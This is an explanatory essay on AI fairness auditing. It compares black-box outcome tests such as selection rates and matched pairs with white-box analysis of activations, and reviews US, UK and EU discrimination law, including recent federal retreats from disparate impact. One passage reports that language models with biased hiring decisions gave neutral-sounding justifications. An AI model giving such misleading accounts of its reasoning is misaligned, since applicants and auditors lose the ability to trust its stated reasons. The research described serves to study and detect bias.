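# Should AI fairness audits target internal mechanisms or observable outcomes?

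## What can a fairness audit examine?

A fairness audit is a structured test of whether a system treats or affects groups of people unequally. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. The method is older than AI, and *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) dates audit studies to around the time of the civil rights movement. In the Urban Institute's *All Other Things Being Equal*, a study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, researchers matched Hispanic and African-American testers with white testers of roughly equivalent finances. They compared the treatment and information each tester received when asking about a home loan.

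*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. In 2023, lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for a conventional home purchase loan, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. To find out whether a lending model adds to that gap, an auditor can study the model's decisions or the computation behind them, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

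### Four measurements on one mortgage model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had a language model read short mortgage applications and answer each with one letter, A for approve or B for deny. They used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is small by current standards and has public weights, so outsiders can look inside it. Each application gave a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, the loan as a share of the property's value, and a county.

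The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through 48 layers. Each layer combines information from different parts of the text and updates the numbers, using weights fixed during training. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, and they change with every application. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for each possible answer. If A scores higher than B, the application succeeds. An auditor can use the approval margin, which is the score for A minus the score for B, to measure how close the decision was.

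An auditor could measure four things here. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of each group that receives the favorable decision. Calculating it requires only the lender's records. But real applicants differ in income, debt and other ways, so an auditor can't tell from a gap in selection rates alone what caused it.

A matched-pair audit removes those differences. The auditor submits two applications that are alike in every relevant way except for a signal of group membership, and compares the responses. Tripathy and Buckmann submitted 1,500 pairs that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 pairs, and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10.

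Other models do worse on similar tests. Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs from real applications, changing the neighborhood instead of the name. Neighborhood is a proxy, an unprotected feature that stands in for a protected attribute. One of their four models, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of New York applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when the researchers changed the neighborhood to a White one. The paired neighborhoods also differed slightly in relative income, which the researchers matched to within 10%.

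For the third measurement the auditor has to open the model and look for encoding, the presence of group information in the activations, whether or not it affects the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for each White-name application from those for its Black-name twin and averaged the results at every layer:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

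Here $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the activations at layer $l$ for the two halves of pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, so the larger difference was not just an effect of changing the name. The larger difference was still only around 1% of the size of the activations in the two layers where the researchers compared them.

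The fourth measurement is dependence, a causal effect of the encoded group information on the decision. To test for it, the auditor keeps the application the same, changes the model's activations, and observes the output. One method is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added multiples of the average difference to their activations. In layers 18 to 24, adding forty times the difference turned nearly every approval into a denial. No ordinary name changes the activations that much, so the experiment shows that the decision can respond to this information, but not how much it does for real applicants.

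These measurements require different levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and read outputs, which is enough to measure selection rates and compare matched pairs. Measuring encoding and dependence requires white-box access to the model's weights and activations.

### Process and outcome, internal and observable

Matched pairs test the decision process, as encoding and dependence do. Sorting the four by access would wrongly group matched pairs with selection rates as tests of outcome. Ross (2002) explains why in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, a paper on human testers written for a National Research Council workshop. A paired test measures adverse treatment, defined as cases in which a protected characteristic worsens how someone is treated. The auditor sees only responses, but learns something about how the decision was made because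 the two testers differed in no relevant way except group membership.

The same test cannot detect a uniform rule that disadvantages one group more than another. Suppose a lender refuses every loan below a certain size, and Black applicants ask for small loans more often. If two matched testers both request a small loan, the lender will refuse both, and the audit will record equal treatment. Only a comparison of results across all the lender's actual applicants would reveal the gap. US law calls this kind of problem disparate impact and distinguishes it from disparate treatment, which matched testers can detect.

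Methods that equalize outcomes between groups can introduce discrimination between individuals. Sariola describes an experiment on hiring data in which popular methods did this after the researchers made one group of applicants truly better qualified.

So an auditor chooses what to find out and, separately, where to look for evidence. The mortgage model provides an example of each combination.

| | Observable evidence | Internal evidence |
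|---|---|---|
| **Process:** does group membership change how the model handles an application? | Decisions on matched pairs; the reasons given for denials | Group information in the activations; the effect on the decision of altering it |
| **Outcome:** do the groups end up with different results? | Selection rates among real applicants | Approval margins among real applicants, by group |

The approval margin, the least familiar entry, is how far an applicant's score is from the cut-off. Two groups may have equal selection rates while one group's successful applicants are just above the cut-off. If the lender then becomes stricter, that group will lose more approvals, and an auditor who has the margins can predict this. Compared within matched pairs, the same margins would be evidence about process. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examines both internal and observable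 evidence about hiring. It compares hiring rates by race and sex, and also a score, computed from the activations, for how much expertise the model attributes to a candidate. Neither differed significantly between groups.

Auditors can also examine observable evidence of process beyond the decision itself. Agarwal and colleagues had their models choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. Systems that combine several models leave longer records. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) covers hiring committees of AI agents, which could mark a candidate for further investigation before voting. In one British comparison, a single GPT model investigated White and Black candidates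 at nearly the same rate, above 87% for both. The same model working as a committee investigated 30.5% of White candidates and 35.7% of Black ones, a difference an auditor can find in the logs.

Such records do not always show what drove a decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models whose hiring decisions were measurably biased still wrote neutral-sounding justifications for them.

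The literature does not use "process" and "outcome" consistently. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) use a two-by-two table that crosses "same prediction?" with "same reasoning?". They measure reasoning by using the model's gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to its score. In their scheme, process is internal by definition, and a matched-pair comparison of decisions would count as an outcome test. A lender's report that its model passed an "outcome audit" therefore may not make clear which test the auditor ran.

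### Five kinds of internal difference

If an auditor with white-box access finds that the mortgage model's activations differ by race, the difference could reflect any of at least five situations, which call for different responses.

The information may be *encoded but unused*. For example, the model registers that a name is typical of Black Americans but would make the same decision if it did not. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from a model's activations. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains that researchers moved beyond them because a successful probe doesn't show whether the attribute affects the model's predictions, which only an intervention can test. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found something close to this in a model that predicted how demographic groups answer survey questions. At some places inside the model, the arrangement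 of the groups matched their real differences of opinion fairly well, with correlations up to 0.63. Yet swapping the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani did find one causal pathway that held up statistically, so the information was barely used rather than unused.

*Latent dependence* does not show in ordinary use but would if conditions changed. The mortgage model treats matched applicants alike under the lender's usual instructions, but not when the lender rewrites those instructions, even if the new wording never mentions race. Karvonen and Marks found that models that looked fair in simple paired hiring tests developed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps favored Black and female candidates.

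In *offsetting dependence*, group information has several effects that cancel out. A Black-associated name might make the mortgage model give more credit for a high income but also penalize a thin credit history more, with no net difference in approvals. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this as a way for a model to reach equal outcomes through unequal treatment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found opposing effects in tests of 29 models on otherwise identical candidates. The models rewarded the same skills more in women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, but also penalized these groups more when work experience was missing from their profiles.

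The two effects were far from equal, however. Training the models to follow human preferences raised the log odds of hiring a woman with average qualifications by 0.140 through the reward for skills, and lowered them by only 0.014 through the penalty for missing information. Exact cancellation is a special case. If the effects cancel across many applications but not within each one, some matched pairs will still receive different decisions, and an auditor can find them by looking at individual pairs.

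The remaining two kinds concern accuracy, so they can overlap with the others: a latent dependence might improve or worsen decisions once it surfaced. There can be *dependence that makes decisions more accurate for each group*. If a career break predicts missed payments differently for women and for men, a mortgage model that takes sex into account could judge both more accurately. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this into a test with two conditions. Write $R_g(h)$ for the error rate of model $h$ on group $g$, $h_0$ for a model that ignores group membership, and $h_g$ for the predictions tailored to group $g$. Then for every group $g$ and every other group $g'$:

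$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'})$$

A model passes this test if each group does at least as well as it would if the model ignored group membership, and at least as well as it would with another group's predictions. The test assumes that people want accurate predictions, which is reasonable for a medical diagnosis but less so for a loan, where a risky applicant would prefer a mistaken approval.

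*Dependence that worsens decisions for one group* violates those conditions. The mortgage model might take a pattern that holds for most applicants of one sex, apply it to older women, for whom it fails, and so deny more women who would have repaid. In a medical example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnea cut its overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue that enforcement in credit gives too little attention to predictions that are less valid for some protected groups than for others.

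### The case for each target

One argument for auditing observable behavior is that controls on a model's inputs are weak. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) uses a simulated lender built on real mortgage data to argue that removing race from the inputs does not make an algorithm non-discriminatory, and that regulators should test its results instead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds practical reasons to use black-box audits, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs. Their evidence can be attributed definitively to the system, and the same test works on any model. They also cost less and expose no proprietary code. Cen and Alur accept that such audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions.

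The argument for auditing mechanisms is that tests cover only a sample of a model's behavior. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that two models with identical distributions of predictions may judge groups by entirely different criteria. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that access to weights and activations lets auditors run stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly.

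Both sides can cite the hiring experiments of Karvonen and Marks. A black-box test with a more realistic prompt exposed the race and gender gaps. Editing the race and gender information in the activations then reduced them to under 2.5%, which no change of prompt had reliably done.

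## Does discrimination law forbid unequal treatment, unequal results, or both?

US employment law forbids both. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating someone worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call disparate treatment. It also bars disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, unless the employer can adequately justify the practice.

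UK and EU law make a similar distinction but set the boundary differently. In the United States, the Justice Department has maintained since June 2026 that disparate impact, as federal agencies have applied it for decades, is unconstitutional. What an audit can prove in a US case now depends partly on who is suing and under which law.

### How Title VII came to cover results

As enacted in 1964, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination "because of" a protected attribute and did not mention unequal results. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the executive branch by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces how the law came to cover them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black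 workers more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation."

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to apply the same rule to constitutional claims. A neutral law does not violate equal protection just because it burdens one race more than another; the challenger has to prove a discriminatory purpose. So liability for results in the United States comes from particular statutes.

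*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) made it harder to challenge unequal results. Workers who sued an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on figures showing that nonwhite workers held most of the canning jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Court required them to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, reasoning that employers would otherwise adopt quotas to protect themselves. It also required the workers to prove that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the rule on the burden of proof but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

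Since then, a disparate-impact case has had three steps. Suppose an employer screens résumés with a model that marks people down for gaps in their employment, and a rejected woman sues.

1. She has to show that this particular practice causes the model to reject women more often.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." It might produce evidence that people with gaps do the job less well.
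3. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller effect on women, such as a model that ignores gaps for parental leave.

The first step is difficult when the screener is a language model, because no line of code lowers scores for gaps and she may not know that the model responds to them. Under an exception in the 1991 Act, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if she shows that she cannot separate its elements for analysis. Better tools for examining models might weaken that argument, because an employer could reply that the elements are separable.

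*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer may do once it finds a gap. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Court left employers free to consider, while designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. The safest time to audit a hiring model is therefore before using it on applicants. An employer that scored real applicants, found a gap and then rescored them by race would be in much the same position as New Haven.

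Each claim calls for different audit evidence:

| Claim | What someone has to show | Audit evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparate treatment** | Plaintiff: the employer intentionally treated them worse because of a protected attribute | Decisions on matched pairs; the effect on the decision of altering group information in the activations; records of what the employer knew |
| **Disparate impact, step 1** | Plaintiff: a particular practice causes a gap | Selection rates among real applicants; tests that change one feature or component at a time |
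| **Disparate impact, step 2** | Employer: the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | How well the model's scores predict later job performance, overall and for each group |
| **Disparate impact, step 3** | Plaintiff: the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | Accuracy and selection rates of alternative models |

Encoding without dependence would not establish any of these, because it neither worsens an applicant's treatment nor changes a group's results.

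### Intent when a model decides

A disparate-treatment claim has a causal element and a mental element. Matched pairs can provide strong evidence of the causal element. The Office of Legal Counsel cites Supreme Court authority that "because of" implies a but-for cause, one without which the outcome would have been different. If an auditor changes only the name on an application and the decision flips, the name was a but-for cause of that decision.

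The mental part is harder to apply to a model. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of discriminatory motive critical, but added that courts can sometimes infer it from differences in treatment alone. A human manager who accepts a white applicant and rejects an otherwise identical Black applicant probably had race in mind. A model has no motive of the kind the law requires, so courts would have to infer the motive of a developer or an employer, who may not have known what the model was doing.

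In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that the number and speed of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, were enough for the disparate-impact claim to proceed. The intentional discrimination claim failed because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

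A plaintiff might get around the problem in two ways. One is to show that the employer's policy itself sorts people by a protected attribute. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect future children. The Supreme Court held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant because the policy explicitly treated women differently. The same reasoning would probably apply to an employer that instructed a model to consider applicants' race. It is much less clear that the reasoning applies when a model infers race from a name without being told to.

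The other way is to show that the employer knew. Suppose an audit reveals that a model rejects Black applicants but accepts otherwise identical white applicants, and the employer keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that awareness of unequal consequences is not enough to prove a discriminatory purpose. But *Feeney* concerned a neutral rule, whereas this employer would know that its tool was treating individuals differently by race, which looks much closer to intent. An audit of process could then supply evidence that race caused the rejections and, once someone at the company had read it, some evidence of intent.

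Workday's defense also concerns process. The company told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics." That may well be true, but race can show up in a model's activations even if nobody trained the model to identify it, as Tripathy and Buckmann found with a general-purpose model reading mortgage applications. An auditor would have to test whether the hiring tool itself encodes protected characteristics and whether its outputs depend on them.

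### How proxies blur the two theories

If a manager rejects applicants from certain neighborhoods to keep out Black workers, that is disparate treatment. If she rejects them because she thinks long commutes make people quit, the practice is neutral, and a plaintiff would have to argue disparate impact. The two cases could involve the same rule and the same results, and differ only in her reason for choosing the rule.

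Training keeps whatever patterns help a model predict, and nobody records a reason for any of them. Where the lending models that Agarwal and colleagues tested treated neighborhoods differently, they may have been responding to ethnic makeup or to something correlated with it. Matched pairs can rule out rival explanations one at a time, as the researchers roughly did for income. An auditor might address the question more directly by removing the information about ethnicity from the model's activations and leaving the rest of the neighborhood information alone. If the gap then closed, that would suggest the model had been using neighborhood as a stand-in for ethnicity. The test's reliability would depend on how well the auditor could remove one kind of information without disturbing the other.

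Courts are beginning to see such claims. In March 2026, Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint gave no facts about how the software discriminated. The plaintiffs then amended it to name data points that they said often accompany such conditions, including interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns typical of treatment and recovery, HR Dive reported. On June 22, Lin declined to dismiss the claim that Workday's software uses such proxies for disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The plaintiffs will still need evidence that the software responds to these data points, which is a factual question about process.

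### Direct and indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot* gives the example of a workplace that bans all headgear, which disadvantages Muslim, Jewish and Sikh employees even though the ban applies to everyone. Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, the employer can defend such a rule by showing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

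Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. It is close to disparate treatment, except that the claimant does not have to prove intent. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of state pension age swim for free, and women reached that age at 60 and men at 65. Mr. James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. Although the council had meant to help pensioners, the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach that year in *Dekker*, where an employer had refused to hire a pregnant woman for financial reasons. Since only women can be pregnant, the court treated the refusal as direct sex discrimination.

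In both cases the decision-maker used a criterion other than sex, and the court looked past it because it was so closely tied to sex. This gives claimants a way to argue that an algorithm discriminates directly, which US law does not clearly offer. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, and that the usual focus on indirect discrimination is legally flawed. The classification matters because, except in age cases, an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination, even by showing that its algorithm was accurate or served a legitimate aim.

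The argument depends on what makes discrimination direct. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) describes an approach based on the criterion the decision-maker applied, under which discrimination is indirect if that criterion is neutral on its face. The paper offers an alternative, under which discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards someone's protected characteristic as a reason for treating them badly. An algorithm can apply a criterion as well as a person can, but it is doubtful that an algorithm regards anything as a reason, so the alternative would raise the problem of intent again in another form.

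Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn the first approach into two tests for EU law. A claimant would need to establish both proxy capacity, meaning that a feature is tied closely enough to a protected characteristic to stand in for it, and proxy use, meaning that the algorithm relies on the feature in that way. These tests are similar to encoding and dependence, so an auditor who has measured both inside a model has much of the evidence the tests require.

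The comparison with *James* is imperfect, however, because pension age divided men from women exactly for people between 60 and 64, whereas a name or an address predicts race much less reliably. A model can combine many such clues to predict race more accurately, but it is unsettled how accurate the combination must be before a court would call the treatment direct discrimination.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

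In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The department holds that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination.

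The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, followed in June 2026 with a new enforcement plan. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the plan prioritizes disparate treatment, which the agency considers inherently more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases." Her point is that these tools can produce unequal results that no one at the company intended, which disparate impact covers and disparate treatment mostly doesn't.

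On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office reasoned that nearly every hiring practice has unequal effects on some protected group, so employers who face liability for those effects will make decisions according to race to avoid it, as New Haven did. The Constitution bars the government from requiring race discrimination, and the office concluded that it also bars the government from pressuring employers into it.

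The opinion reinterprets the statute to avoid striking it down. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent and limits liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) in support, in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly. It also rereads *Griggs*, in which the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. In the office's view, the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and imposed its written test on the day Title VII took effect.

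The new reading changes all three steps. A plaintiff has to show, from the first complaint onward, that the specific practice caused the gap and that outside factors did not. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. A plaintiff who proposes an alternative has to prove that it would work equally well, including on cost, and loses if that is reasonably debatable.

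The woman the résumé model rejected would find this very difficult. The employer could defend penalizing employment gaps by saying that skills get rusty, without studying whether they do. If courts adopted this reading, an employer could probably defend most unintended disparities that a model had learned from past data.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, replied in November. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the opinion misdescribes the doctrine, since the statute does not require racial proportionality, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in a primer on the opinion that *Callais* was about voting and that Congress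 responded to *Wards Cove* by putting the burden of justification back on employers.

The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and required employers to demonstrate business necessity, and it is hard to see why it would have done so if almost any rational purpose were enough. The office's constitutional worry is more substantial. New Haven did discard a test because of the race of those who passed it, and the Supreme Court has warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could push employers toward quotas. But one city's behavior doesn't show how employers generally respond, and *Ricci* already makes what New Haven did unlawful.

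### Who is still liable

The opinion guides the federal executive branch but does not bind courts, and Title VII itself has not changed. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact suits. Courts may still come to agree with the opinion, and Crowell & Moring expect employers to use its arguments in their defense. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional* (2026), which welcomes the opinion, predicts that the issue will instead reach the Supreme Court through EEOC suits against companies that made race-conscious decisions. The companies would reply that they were avoiding disparate-impact liability, and the Court would have to rule on whether that liability is constitutional.

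Meanwhile, federal agencies have been changing their own rules. Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have told employers how to check a hiring test for unequal results and how to show that it predicts performance. They also introduced the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. In July 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House its own proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule.

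Lending and housing fall under other statutes. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. For housing, the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), and an agency cannot overrule that decision. The Court attached conditions, including a demanding standard for proving that a policy caused the disparity. The Justice Department now wants to apply similar conditions to employment.

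Private suits continue, as in the Workday case. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's case log, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion. The age claim could be very large. It has preliminary certification as a nationwide collective action, and Sellers reports that, according to court filings, Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

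State law also creates liability. Lin held in June that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the people it screens and the jobs are outside California, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters in the state. Under California's regulations on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, a company's anti-bias testing, or its failure to do any, is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defense. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated tools. Colorado has passed a law specifically on AI. The version HR Dive described in March 2026, then due to take effect at the end of June, would require employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination.

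### Does the federal shift make evidence about process more valuable?

If the EEOC mainly pursues disparate treatment, a gap in selection rates alone will rarely draw its attention, but a matched-pair audit showing that the same applicant does worse under a Black-associated name might. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, but wants plaintiffs to rule out innocent explanations. Evidence about how a model reached its decisions could help rule out those explanations, for instance by showing that a penalty for certain neighborhoods operates through race and has little to do with commuting.

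Evidence about results may also become scarcer. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026) reports that on December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to file yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. The agency had used those figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Auditors can still run matched pairs without such data.

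But the shift is toward what people intended, and showing that a model's decisions depend on race does not show that an employer wanted them to, or even knew. Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed for lack of plausible allegations about Workday's intent. Emails and meeting notes might have supported such allegations, but a diagram of the software's activations would not obviously have done so. Private plaintiffs and states can also still sue over results, so a company that stopped measuring selection rates because the EEOC had lost interest would be taking a serious risk.

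The shift seems to help matched-pair audits the most. They give direct evidence of whether a protected attribute changed a decision, they are cheap, and a judge can follow them. Internal evidence adds less in US courts for now. It helps mainly in disputes over proxies, where it may be impossible to tell from decisions alone what a feature is standing in for. It could count for more in the UK and EU, where a claimant who shows that an algorithm relied on a close enough proxy doesn't have to prove intent.

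Plaintiffs would first have to obtain a company's audit findings. In June 2026, the judge in the Workday case ruled that the company need not hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege covers it. A company that has its lawyers commission an audit may therefore be able to keep the findings out of court, and outsiders without white-box access cannot repeat the internal tests.

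## What can an auditor learn from decisions alone?

An auditor who has only an employer's past decisions can compare selection rates across groups. An auditor who can also submit test applications can run matched pairs. Both methods are decades older than language models, and economists and lawyers have found weaknesses in each. Some of these weaknesses are less serious when a model makes the decisions, and others are more serious.

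### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a screening tool recommends 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants for interviews. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

$$\frac{0.22}{0.30} \approx 0.73$$

The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so this tool fails. It would pass if it recommended at least 24% of the Black applicants.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so auditors usually add a significance test:

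$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had the same chance of selection, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 22% give a $z$ of 1.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the same rates give a $z$ of 4.08, and the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. At a very large employer, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 28% differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.93, which is close to equal.

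The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that recommends 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects Black applicants four times as often.

The four-fifths rule is only a screen, since an employer can still justify a tool that fails it. The rule's official source is the Uniform Guidelines. Other agencies could keep using these guidelines even if the EEOC withdraws them, according to the EEOC's summary of its plan, quoted in the National Law Review.

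### New York City's audit law

New York City requires bias audits based on impact ratios under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city unless they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council that the audit must be less than a year old and that the employer must publish information about it.

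*Null Compliance* (2024) describes this law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It also points out that the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. Such an audit would have missed the age and disability claims in the Workday case. The law does not require matched pairs or set a ratio that a tool must reach.

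A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

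### A hiring tool that passes overall and fails by job

The way auditors add up the numbers is a problem that better enforcement would not fix. Outsiders rarely see real hiring decisions, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analyzed 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

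Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result.

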